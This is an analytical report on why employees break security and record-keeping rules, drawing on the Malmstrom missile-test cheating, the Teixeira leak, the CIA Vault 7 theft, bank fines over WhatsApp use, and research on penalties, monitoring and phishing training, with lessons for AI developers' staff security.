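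It is also unclear how far the cheating had spread. Investigators found no evidence of it outside Malmstrom, but they searched phones at Malmstrom and mostly asked questions at other bases. Wilson said every ICBM crew member was asked about compromised tests, and that investigators had no lead connecting the phones to another base. Crews at Malmstrom had kept the secret for two years, so denials from crews at other bases are weak evidence that those crews did not cheat.

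Wilson said that the incident would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. If the other two wings were equally obsessed with perfect scores and nobody there cheated, pressure alone was not enough to cause the cheating, and the ringleaders were a large part of the cause. If cheating at the other wings went undetected, the scoring system looks much more to blame.

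Fujii-Takamoto (2016), an Air Force officer, argued in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, a thesis written at the service's own university, that the official explanation left out the history. He blamed nearly 25 years of neglect after the Cold War, when the Air Force moved the missile force from one command to another and treated it as a dying occupation. On this view, changing the tests would help only if the service also made missile work a respected career. He worried that improvements would stall with each change of Air Force leadership, and recommended a review of integrity across the service. The thesis argues about causes and does not measure what the reforms achieved.

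The history he recounts gives reason to doubt that dismissing commanders is enough. In 2007 a bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads across the country, and the Air Force did not know where they were for 36 hours. In 2008, after that and another nuclear mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed both the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. Even so, the Malmstrom officers were sharing answers by late 2011. The dismissals may even have made commanders more anxious to show their superiors perfect results. That is a guess, though it fits Wilson's description of inspections intended to eliminate all human error.

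### What supervisors saw in Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. The work required access to systems holding highly classified intelligence but did not require him to read it. He shared secrets, including documents about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet.

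He kept his access to classified intelligence even though his supervisors had noticed his behavior several times. According to memos that prosecutors later filed in court, he was seen taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and a supervisor told him to stop. In October he attended an intelligence briefing and asked very specific questions, after being told to stop digging into such material. In January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

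The Air Force's inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew of as many as four incidents that they were required to report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* says the leaks might have ended months earlier if any of the three had reported properly. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* explains that the inquiry was separate from the criminal case and also looked at organisations outside the unit.

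The silence was at least partly deliberate. Britzky's *US Air Force disciplines 15 people following investigation* reported the finding that individuals "intentionally failed" to report documented concerns. The inspector general attributed some of this to fear that security officials might overreact.

A supervisor can reasonably worry about an overreaction. If she reports the notes, the security office may suspend the airman's access, and he may lose his job over what she thinks is curiosity. Her team would then have to cover his night shifts. She may have hurt a harmless colleague for nothing, and even if her report stops a leak early, hardly anyone will know how bad the leak would have been.

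Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 1% chance he is leaking, and that she would lose $50,000 in pay and prospects if he is and her silence is later discovered. Silence then has an expected cost of $500. If she would pay $2,000 to avoid the trouble of reporting him, she will say nothing unless she feels bound by duty or conscience. The Air Force would need to quadruple the penalty to offset that trouble. It could get the same result by making reporting much less trouble, for example by having a security officer quietly review what the airman had been viewing before anyone suspended him. The review would probably turn up suspicious activity if he were guilty, and he would lose nothing if he were innocent.

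The memos may have made supervisors more comfortable with not reporting problems outside the unit. A supervisor who writes a memo can later prove that they acted, but a memo that stays in the unit does not force a security officer to do anything. Requiring supervisors to send a copy of every such memo to someone outside the unit would remove the option of keeping it internal, although they might then write fewer memos.

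The unit's leaders had also made the rule he was breaking less clear by encouraging computer support staff to attend intelligence briefings, so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general considered this improper because the briefings contained more classified information than the staff needed and made it harder to tell when to question a person's need to know. It would have felt petty to report an airman for reading more about a subject his commanders had invited him to hear about.

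### The penalties at Otis

The Air Force announced in December 2023 that it had disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel. The penalties went from removal from position to non-judicial punishment under military law. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy.

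When the Air Force identified Teixeira as the source, it also reassigned the group's work to other organisations, and it had not returned the work eight months later, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). This may have been a precaution rather than a punishment, but people who had never supervised him lost their usual work. The prospect of that could persuade staff to watch each other more closely, but it could also persuade them not to report an incident outside the unit if they think reporting it will have the same result as a leak.

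Threatening to punish staff who fail to report concerns works better if the punishment does not depend on whether a leak follows. All 15 penalties followed one of the most embarrassing leaks in years. A supervisor elsewhere who ignored the same behaviour in an airman who was merely curious probably went unpunished. The Air Force could test whether staff report concerns by occasionally having someone take notes where notes are forbidden and counting how many witnesses tell the security office. It should promptly thank those who do, even when the concern turns out to be unfounded.

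Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of keeping and passing on national defence information, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November. A court-martial later added a dishonourable discharge. His supervisors never faced the threat of such a severe sentence. They had to weigh a small chance of an administrative penalty against the unpleasant week they would have if they acted.

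### The CIA unit that built hacking tools

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence created software for cyber operations. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the software under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016.

The task force estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower one, because the network did not monitor what its users did. It had other weaknesses too:

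- Users shared administrator passwords. Even a perfect log would have shown only that somebody with the password had copied a file.
- The unit had not separated most of its sensitive tools into compartments, so a person who needed one could often reach others.
- There were no effective controls on removable media, such as portable drives.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely, which increased the amount that one person could steal.

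The task force called the unit's daily security practices "woefully lax". It said this was because the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems, and that the unit's culture too often favoured creativity and collaboration over security.

The engineers at the CIA unit had probably found that sharing a password got a tool finished sooner, and that nobody objected. The State Department would have treated password sharing as at least an infraction. However, the task force accepted that the CIA unit's network, which had been certified, had met all the agency's requirements. Managers had little basis for punishing individual engineers. The usual test of just culture is whether a colleague would have behaved differently, and managers would have struggled to find one who did.

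The claim that the engineers' careers depended on the tools they produced is an inference, because the released parts of the report, which the CIA heavily redacted, describe the unit's priorities but not how it decided promotions. They also do not name anyone the agency disciplined over the unit's practices, though it may have disciplined people.

The task force explained why responsibility was hard to assign. The agency let the people who ran specialised networks decide how, or whether, to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so "no one was accountable". The task force also thought it unfair to blame the unit's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft.

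That is fair to the newcomers, but it means that managers who neglect security may have moved on before anyone discovers the damage. They keep the credit for the tools their teams delivered, while their successors inherit the risk. One remedy is to record who accepted each security exception and when, so that a later inquiry can reach that person. Having to sign for a shared password may also persuade a manager to set up separate accounts instead.

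The unit kept the final versions of its tools in a better protected location called the Gold folder. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have this folder. WikiLeaks had published older material even though the folder held newer and more useful versions. The leaked material came from the same unit and staff, so this suggests that ordinary protections can work against an insider. The folder's size may also have helped, because it held several terabytes and was therefore harder to export.

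### Joshua Schulte

The employee was Joshua Schulte, a software engineer. Prosecutors said that he was angry about how managers had handled his dispute with a colleague, and that he used administrator access they had tried to take away. In 2022 a jury convicted him over the theft. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the task force's findings became public after prosecutors mentioned them during his case and Senator Ron Wyden asked for a copy.

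Schulte's 40-year sentence is among the harshest penalties for leaking, and he could have known that he risked a very long one. His case doesn't show that such sentences fail to deter, because people who were deterred would not appear in court records. But the sentence punished only the thief, and other people made most of the choices that left the material easy to steal. An engineer who shared a password saved a few minutes and faced no penalty.

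The task force also found that the agency had failed to recognise, or act together on, warning signs about a person or people with access. Human resources, medical staff, security and line managers did not always share what they knew. The CIA's security reviews of powerful users focused on its main office network and left out people with similar powers on specialised networks, including some developers. As a result, the engineers who could do the most damage received less scrutiny than an administrator of the office email. The delay in extending monitoring to them came partly from budgets and partly from what the task force called cultural resistance.

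### How long the penalties took

No colleague's report exposed any of these breaches, and neither did a routine check:

| Case | Earliest known breach | How it came to light | Penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmstrom cheating | November 2011 | Drug investigation | March 2014 | 28 months |
| Silence about Teixeira | September 2022 | Leaked documents spread online | December 2023 | 15 months |
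| Schulte's theft | Spring 2016 | WikiLeaks published documents | February 2024 | Almost 8 years |

A missile officer who joined the cheating ring at the start could have cheated on more than 70 tests before anything happened to him. Each time, he would have learned that cheating was safe, despite the penalties in the regulations. A mild penalty after the second or third test would probably have deterred him more than the possibility of a court-martial.

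Famous leaks like these are also poor evidence of how often spies succeed. Teixeira wanted to impress people online and WikiLeaks wanted readers, so both made the thefts visible. The CIA's task force admitted that if a foreign state had quietly received the tools instead, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

In August 2020, after the CIA's losses and before Teixeira's leaks, the Defense Science Board's *Strengthening Counterintelligence Capabilities Against the “Insider” Threat* criticized the Defense Department for not absorbing the lessons of earlier cases. Insiders had bypassed security on classified networks relatively easily, and important controls were still missing or broken. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, found progress across the department's 44 components "quite slow" and could not imagine a good excuse for the neglect.

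One explanation is that the head of a component has little incentive to add controls. He has to pay for them this year, out of a budget that could buy something more visible, and a serious leak in the component is unlikely before he moves to his next post. The board's recommendations were mostly about technology, such as encrypting portable drives and rating the risk that employees pose, and it suggested cheaper tools where a lack of money was holding up monitoring. It would also have been worth counting each component's progress in its leader's next evaluation.

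## Banks that cut pay for using unapproved messaging apps

In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley had fined staff who used WhatsApp and similar apps for bank business, in some cases more than $1 million each. Regulators had fined the bank $200 million over the same practice. Most of these people were busy, well-paid professionals taking the same shortcut as their bosses, so they are a better comparison than spies for an AI engineer who takes code home for the weekend.

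### Why banks must keep messages

US law requires a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for clients or itself, to keep every message it sends or receives about its business for at least three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses these records to check for fraud. In the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), then-SEC chair Gary Gensler cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example of misconduct over unofficial channels. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has similar recordkeeping rules.

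A bank can archive its own email, but it has no copy of WhatsApp messages on employees' phones, so banks told staff not to use such apps for work. An employee who texts a client about a deal breaks this policy, and the bank breaks the law if it doesn't keep the message.

### What the firms paid

JPMorgan was the first to pay, in December 2021, with $125 million going to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. It admitted that staff across the firm had openly done business on personal devices from January 2018 to November 2020. The managers responsible for enforcing the policy against this were doing it too. The SEC said the missing messages had hindered several of its investigations.

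Fortune (2022) reported that eight large firms, including Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Barclays, agreed in September 2022 to pay the SEC $125 million each. Because the SEC fines were equal, they did not reflect any differences in how well the eight firms had policed their staff. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) put the two agencies' total at $2.01 billion by then.

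The penalties eventually totaled nearly $3.6 billion, according to Compliance Week's running count, *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*. About $2.3 billion of that came from 95 SEC actions. The SEC announced its last major round in January 2025, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million.

### The rule after the fines stopped

The SEC's new leaders think the campaign was a mistake. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, called it "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief* (2025). In its enforcement results published in April, the SEC (2026) called the 95 cases a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors.

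Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) defends the fines as holding firms accountable, and points out that JPMorgan also had to overhaul how it disciplined staff. Both views have some merit. A missing text message does not by itself cost an investor anything, but the SEC would struggle to find harm in messages that nobody kept.

The rule still applies. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling against the brokerage Arete, which had argued that the rule was too vague and that the whole industry had the same problem. The judge replied that repetition does not necessarily excuse misconduct. The SEC had continued to pursue that charge under its new leadership, and it also refused to undo earlier settlements. However, Commissioner Mark Uyeda said in March that the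 agency would no longer prioritise cases about unapproved messaging alone (Nicodemus, 2026).

The SEC may loosen its record-keeping rules. Its July 2026 agenda included record-keeping reform for broker-dealers and investment advisers, according to Mondaq's *SEC Watch* (2026). *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reports that by 30 November the agency had told the White House it could soon propose a change for advisers.

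FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, continues to fine firms. In January 2026 the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards agreed to pay $750,000. It had banned texting for business but had no procedure for checking whether anyone obeyed, according to Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching*.

### How Morgan Stanley divided the bill

The best account of Morgan Stanley's deductions is a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Morgan Stanley hits bankers with $1m penalties for messaging breaches* (2023). It relies on unnamed sources, and the bank declined to comment. Free Malaysia Today's *Morgan Stanley penalises employees up to US$1mil for WhatsApp breaches* (2023) gives much the same account, citing two sources.

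By these accounts, the deductions ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million per person. The bank used a points system based on how many messages someone had sent, how senior they were, and whether they had received earlier warnings. Depending on the amount, it clawed back past bonuses or planned to dock future pay.

Earlier warnings are probably the fairest of these factors, because someone who has been warned can hardly claim not to know the rule. Seniority also makes sense as a factor, because a junior banker has little choice about answering when a managing director texts about a deal.

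The number of messages is a cruder measure because it partly reflects how busy a person was. Morgan Stanley trains staff to move even texts about meeting times to an official channel, because such exchanges often lead to more substantive discussions. A banker who arranged 200 meetings by text could therefore have a higher count than one who sent a client a single improper tip.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2022) reports that investigators sampled the messages of about 30 people and found that substantially all of them had used unapproved channels. Under the usual test of just culture, most of the bank's staff could have defended themselves by saying that their colleagues did the same. A points system is a reasonable response because it lets the bank cut pay slightly for a junior banker who copied everyone else and heavily for a director who had already been warned.

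The settlement also required an outside consultant to check whether the bank had penalised people consistently across business lines and levels of seniority. This was sensible, because a bank has a reason to go easy on the staff who bring in the most money.

The Financial Times reported that Credit Suisse and HSBC dismissed bankers over unapproved messaging. *Morgan Stanley fines employees over messaging breaches*, a Bloomberg article in Financial Planning, calls Morgan Stanley "the latest bank" to make individual staff bear part of the cost.

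In a few cases, senior executives told employees to use unapproved apps and then delete the messages, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC charge several firms with recordkeeping failures* (2022). This is much worse than texting for convenience because deleting the evidence is a deliberate breach. Dismissal is much easier to justify for the executive who ordered the deletion than for the employee who obeyed.

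FINRA can also punish individuals directly. MirrorWeb's *Off-Channel Enforcement*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that FINRA fined and suspended a Wells Fargo broker for sending unapproved texts and then deleting them. By January 2026, FINRA had barred another person from the industry. A bar resembles the loss of a security clearance because the person cannot avoid it by joining a rival brokerage.

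### Whether bankers changed their habits

Morgan Stanley's earlier discipline had not stopped unapproved messaging. According to the SEC, the bank had imposed financial penalties, written warnings and dismissals for it, and had publicised them internally to deter others. In 2020 it fired at least two senior employees in its commodities division. Between May 2020 and September 2021, one associate on a derivatives desk exchanged more than 2,500 unapproved messages with colleagues, including several managing directors.

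The low chance of detection probably explains a lot of this. The bank asked staff to attest once a year that they were following the rules, but it had no adequate system for checking. Suppose an associate sends 2,500 messages, each saves her one minute, and she values her time at $200 an hour. The messages are worth about $8,300 to her, so a $50,000 deduction would deter her only if she thought the chance of getting it was at least one in six. Someone who had been texting managing directors for a year without consequences would have thought the chance was far lower.

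There is less evidence about what happened after the large fines. *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) reported that experts thought the campaign had increased firms' efforts to comply. That is plausible, but it is an opinion about what firms did, and bankers may have changed their behaviour less than compliance departments did. Later fines don't show whether bankers changed their behaviour either, because regulators often punish a firm for messages its staff sent years earlier.

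Even if a bank measured a fall in texting on unapproved apps, it would be hard to tell whether the pay cuts caused it, because banks changed their tools and their penalties at about the same time. Morgan Stanley had revised its policies, increased training and begun changing its technology before the September 2022 settlement, and news of the pay deductions came four months after it. Staff were also returning to their offices after the pandemic, which would have reduced their need to text each other.

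Banks differed in the alternatives they offered. Maurin (2023), in *Clients versus compliance*, found that most had chosen an outright ban, while some wanted technology that could monitor private messaging. Banks with an approved app could be usefully compared with banks that had only a ban if somebody had sampled phones at both. If staff with the app texted much less, and both groups faced similar deductions, the app would explain much of the difference.

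The SEC has brought no similar cases since the January 2025 round, but the banks that bought approved apps presumably still have them, which gives another opportunity to separate the two effects. A bank could again sample 30 willing employees' phones. If unapproved texting has returned even though the approved app works as well as before, fear of fines was probably the main reason it had fallen. If it has stayed low, better tools or new habits are the likelier explanation, although FINRA's continuing fines complicate the comparison. A sample of texts would also miss any staff who have switched to phone calls or disappearing messages.

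Regulators reduced penalties for firms that reported their own violations. Some of these firms paid 10% of what comparable firms did, according to Alston & Bird (2024). The CFTC also gave the bank Truist a substantially lower penalty after it reported itself (Horowitz, *SEC and CFTC Fine Firms $474 Million for Recordkeeping Violations*).

It is unclear whether banks were equally lenient with employees who admitted breaches, but they did give staff a way to correct some of them. Many banks now require anyone with work messages on a personal device to photograph them and send the pictures to the compliance department. A banker whose client texts him first can therefore fix the problem in a minute, and he has little reason to hide it unless he expects the forwarded messages to count against him.

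### When a company's fine reaches an employee's pay

A fine on a company normally costs each employee very little, like the $10 that the engineer in the earlier example lost on her shares. Morgan Stanley's bankers lost far more because several conditions together allowed the bank to pass the cost on to particular people.

| Condition | Large banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators impose heavy fines for a staff habit | Yes, including $200 million each for JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley | Not so far, as far as is publicly known |
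| The company can find out who did it | Often, from messages on personal phones | Often for copied files, rarely for conversations |
| The company can still withhold or recover pay | Yes, through bonuses | Partly, through bonuses and unvested shares |
| Rivals also have to penalise the habit | Largely, because regulators fined most big firms | No |

Heavy fines are the most important condition missing from the AI industry. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines than recent American AI laws do, but AI executives have not yet seen regulators fine one competitor after another for the same shortcut, as bank executives did. An AI company can still cut someone's pay without waiting for a regulator, but its managers have less reason to start a dispute with a valuable researcher.

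Evidence of violations is easier to get at banks than at AI developers. A text message stays on both people's phones unless both delete it, and investigators could ask for it later. AI developers can keep good logs of their own systems, but they may need a court order to examine a former employee's laptop, as xAI did with Xuechen Li, and they would have no record of a researcher describing a training method over dinner.

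The two industries look most alike in pay, since AI developers also promise staff a lot of money they have not yet received. Developers could cut unvested shares as banks cut bonuses. But Kahn and Goldman reported that some AI researchers can cash out large stock packages within months, which leaves the employer little to withhold. Staff would also remember OpenAI's threats to cancel vested equity, so a developer that wanted to copy Morgan Stanley would be wise to publish its scale of penalties in advance and apply it only to unvested shares.

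These deductions are a weaker deterrent in both industries because staff can change jobs. If a bank tells a trader in January that it will take $300,000 from his next bonus, he can leave before it does. A clawback of last year's bonus is harder to escape, though the bank may have to sue him for the money. His next employer has probably been fined over its own staff's use of unapproved apps, so it has some reason to ask whether he used them. An AI company that wants to hire an engineer has no comparable reason to care that she once copied her employer's code to her own laptop.

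The harm can also be harder to undo at an AI developer than at a bank. If a bank recovers a missing message six months late, regulators can still read it. An AI developer that finds its code on a personal laptop can delete the file, but it may never know whether somebody else copied it first. A pay deduction a year later comes too late to prevent this, so it is more urgent for an AI developer than for a bank to give staff a convenient approved tool before they use an unapproved one.

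AI developers should also find that easier than banks do. A banker's client chooses which app to use, and may not care about the bank's rules. Engineers mostly share code with colleagues, so their company can choose the tool for everyone involved.

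## What experiments and surveys show about penalties, rewards and training

The banks' experience leaves it unclear how much penalties alone change people's habits. Researchers have studied that question for more than twenty years. Most asked employees whether they expected to be punished and whether they followed the rules. A few observed what employees did, and their results are less encouraging for companies that hope to rely on penalties or training alone.

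### How closely penalties go with compliance

In 2019 two teams published meta-analyses combining the results of many earlier studies on why staff follow security policies. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, by Trang and Brendel, covered 35 studies with 10,547 observations and averaged the correlations between employees' beliefs about penalties and how well they complied. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

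Formal penalties in the table are those the employer imposes. Informal ones include losing colleagues' respect or a manager's goodwill.

| What the employee believes | Studies | Average correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A formal penalty is likely | 33 | 0.33 |
| A formal penalty would be severe | 28 | 0.29 |
| An informal penalty is likely | 4 | 0.31 |
| An informal penalty would be severe | 4 | 0.23 |
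| The penalty would come quickly | 4 | 0.22 |

These relationships are modest. If a company split 200 employees into the 100 who most expect a penalty for breaking the rules and the 100 who least expect one, a correlation of 0.33 would put about 61 of the first group in the more compliant half of the workforce, compared with 39 of the second. This assumes that expectation of a penalty and compliance both follow a bell curve. If the company split employees by how severe they expected the penalty to be, the figures would be about 59 and 41.

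The averages slightly favor the claim, often made to security managers, that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance. The evidence on the speed of punishment comes from only four studies, too few to settle much, and Trang and Brendel advise particular caution about it.

The other team, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, drew on 95 papers. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an appendix that lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, reports that they found medium effects (between 0.30 and 0.50) for both certainty of detection and severity of punishment. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so the second adds less confirmation than it seems to.

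Penalties often look much weaker when researchers account for other influences. In a 2010 study by Siponen and Vance, formal and informal penalties no longer predicted employees' intentions once the model included the excuses people make for breaking a rule. Son found the same in 2011 after accounting for whether employees considered the rules legitimate and shared the values behind them. In a 2012 study by Guo and Yuan, the employer's penalties no longer mattered once the analysis included the disapproval of close colleagues and the employee's own conscience.

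Penalties may still work by changing one of these other things. If a team sees a colleague lose a bonus for taking code home, "everybody does it" becomes a less convincing excuse. If a statistical model already includes the excuse, its estimate of the penalty's effect will leave this out. Similarly, Aurigemma and Mattson reported in 2017 that penalties affected employees' intentions entirely through their attitude to complying.

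### Why stated intentions are weak evidence

Of the 53 publications in the appendix, 49 relied only on self-reports. Researchers typically ask employees whether they intend to follow the security policy, or how likely they would be to do what a character in a short story did. Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between studies that used stories and studies that asked people about their own situation. Because the second kind usually relies on self-reports too, this finding is limited evidence that answers about stories match actual behaviour.

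An engineer may honestly say in a survey that she would never copy code to her own laptop, then do it days later to meet a deadline. Few questionnaires can reproduce the deadline pressure that makes the shortcut valuable.

The correlations may also have little to do with deterrence. Conscientious employees read the security policy, so they are more likely to know that the company monitors them. Someone who takes shortcuts every week without being caught will learn that detection is unlikely, as the Morgan Stanley associate with 2,500 unapproved messages presumably did. In that case, breaking the rules causes the belief that penalties are rare. Either pattern could produce a correlation of 0.33 even if fear of punishment had no effect on compliance.

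Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly telling some employees that a penalty is likely and others that it is not. Several have done so with invented scenarios, but Trang and Brendel left the effects of such experimental changes out of their averages to keep the results comparable. None of the 53 publications describes an experiment that randomly assigned real penalties to real breaches. Such an experiment would be hard to defend to the staff who received the harsher penalties.

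The average correlation between the certainty of a penalty and compliance also varied with culture. It was 0.56 in countries where people readily accept unequal power, such as China and Indonesia, and 0.29 in countries where they don't, such as the United States, Germany and Finland. American developers should therefore expect less from penalties than the overall average implies. These figures shouldn't be used to predict how a particular employee will behave, because the researchers classified countries, not individuals.

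D'Arcy and Hovav reported in 2009 that monitoring and security training had less influence on people who were good with computers, and on people who spent more days away from the office. Many AI engineers are good with computers, and some also spend many days away from the office. They may know, or believe they know, what the monitoring can miss.

Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) want researchers to test the basic assumptions of deterrence theory, since this could show where the theory applies in security. A company could easily check one of these assumptions, that staff know what the penalties are. If an AI developer asked 100 engineers what would happen to someone who shared a login and got widely different answers, it would be too early to consider whether the penalty was severe enough.

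### Paying people to comply

Rewards have received much less study. In *Organizations' Information Security Policy Compliance*, Chen, Ramamurthy and Wen (2012) observed that companies and researchers had largely neglected rewards, and tested them together with punishments in a web-based experiment with working employees. Employees' intentions to comply were stronger when punishments for breaking the policy were stronger and when rewards for following it were larger. The experiment again measured only intentions, so it supports trying rewards but gives little idea of how much compliance a company would get for the money it spent.

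The cost of rewards depends heavily on what the company rewards. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, of whom 1,900 already follow a rule, and offers $1,000 to everyone who follows it. If the offer persuades the other 100, the company will pay $2 million, or $20,000 for each person whose behaviour changed. If it instead pays $1,000 for each useful report of a security weakness and receives 50, it will spend $50,000. Rewards are therefore better suited to uncommon, helpful acts than to things nearly everyone does anyway. Penalties are better suited to rules that most people already follow, because the company imposes them only when someone breaks a rule, and never has to if they deter everyone.

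Rewards can also be non-financial. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute examined employees' engagement in their jobs, their connection to colleagues, and their belief that their employer supported them and treated them fairly. They studied a few insider cases and surveyed a small group of organisations. Perceived support from the employer had the strongest association with fewer insider problems.

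People plausibly rarely steal from an employer they think has treated them well. But a company that treats staff well may also be better at configuring its servers, and a company that has just suffered a theft may introduce intrusive monitoring that makes staff feel less supported. A small survey cannot separate these explanations. Fair treatment is worth having for other reasons, so a company risks little by acting on the result before anyone confirms it.

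### What happened when employers watched and punished

Studies of cyberloafing, or personal internet use at work, provide better evidence. Cyberloafing is a minor offence, but like taking security shortcuts, it is common, deliberate and rarely malicious, and employers can measure it from their own records.

Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) studied an organisation that punished people for breaking its internet policy. The punishments affected both the people punished and their colleagues, as deterrence theory would predict, and the effect lasted for the three months until the data ended. The study had no control group, so something else that happened at the same time, such as a busy season, could explain part of the effect.

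*The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) reports a field quasi-experiment, which compares real workers without assigning them at random. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing at first, and employees worried more about punishment and their privacy. Four months after the monitoring began, the reduction had not lasted.

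The monitoring also led employees to do fewer of the helpful things that nobody required of them, which psychologists call organisational citizenship behaviour. Four months later, the benefit of the monitoring had disappeared, but employees were still doing fewer of these things for the organisation.

This should concern any AI developer that plans to watch its staff more closely, as Anthropic does with its central records and AI searches. Much useful security work is voluntary. An engineer who notices that a former colleague's account still works may not bother to mention it if monitoring has made her feel less generous towards the company. However, cyberloafing is much less serious than copying model weights, and a company might reasonably accept some resentment to catch someone stealing them.

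The two studies may be compatible. Employees in the first study saw colleagues punished, whereas the worry that monitoring alone creates fades if no consequences follow. A 2010 survey by Zoghbi-Manrique-de-Lara and Olivares-Mesa fits this explanation, since it found that monitoring deterred cyberloafing only when combined with penalties. But three and four months are both short, and nobody knows whether the punishments' effect would have lasted through a fourth month.

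Asking people to confirm what they are doing may work better than blocking them or setting a quota. In 2015 Glassman, Prosch and Shao used an employer's records to compare three features of an internet filter: blocking sites, setting a quota, and asking employees to confirm that they wanted to continue. The confirmation was the most effective at reducing cyberloafing. An AI developer could similarly prompt an engineer to give a reason when she starts copying code to an unapproved device. This would catch some mistakes before they caused harm, and make it hard for her to claim later that she hadn't noticed.

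### Training people not to click

The largest field experiments on security behaviour are about phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to steal passwords or install malware. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations of these messages and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun tested phishing training at a large company (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2022). Over 15 months they sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees during their normal work, and showed a training page to only some of those who fell for one. The training did not make employees more resistant, and it appeared to make some of them more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because they took the page as a sign that the company was protecting them.

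Two other measures did better. Warnings on suspicious emails reduced dangerous clicks, and a button for reporting suspicious messages, which employees kept using throughout the study, let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. A single report may be enough for the company to delete the email from every other inbox, which matters because an attacker needs only one person to click.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues also found that training had little effect. They ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, using ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fail the simulations. Training shown to those who clicked lowered failure rates by less than two percentage points on average.

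Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, which helps explain the result. Those who completed an interactive version were less likely to fail later, but people who finish an optional lesson are probably more careful to begin with.

The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. A company can therefore greatly raise or lower its failure rate by choosing a harder or easier email. If one department gets the password message and another gets the vacation message, the company can learn very little from their scores about which is more careful.

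Neither team tested penalties, so people might click less if failing a test cost them money. But their results make such penalties look unfair. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has the same 10% chance of failing any given test, and the company runs ten tests a year, about 65% of employees will fail at least once. If the company disciplines anyone who fails three times, it will discipline about 350 people a year, even though they are no more careless than the rest.

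Penalties for clicking on test phishing emails, like any penalty for honest mistakes, would discourage people from reporting that they had clicked. A company would do better to measure how quickly employees report the test emails and to thank those who click and then report it. Someone who fails the tests far more often than expected by chance may need a hardware key or a different job, but the company should first check whether that person receives more email from strangers.

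### The compliance budget

Each of these studies covers one rule or one kind of lapse, but employees have to follow dozens of rules at once. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham used interviews with employees to describe the combined burden in *The Compliance Budget* (2008). In their account, people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, and will put only so much effort into security before they start looking for ways around it. A rule that seems reasonable by itself can push them past that limit.

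The deterrence formula treats each shortcut as a separate choice. The compliance budget implies that the choices affect each other, so a company that adds a control in one place can cause a breach in another.

Suppose an engineer will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a day (an invented figure). She logs in again every hour, gets a colleague's approval for one sensitive request, and moves files by a slow approved route. Then the company asks her to fill in a daily form about her activities.

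| Daily task | Before the form | With the form | With the form and a faster login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight logins | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One approval | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Approved file transfer | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Activity form | None | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 16 minutes |

The daily form puts her four minutes over her limit. Software enforces the logins and the approval, and her manager checks the form, so the file transfer is the only step she can skip. She starts emailing files to herself instead, and the company loses control of its code.

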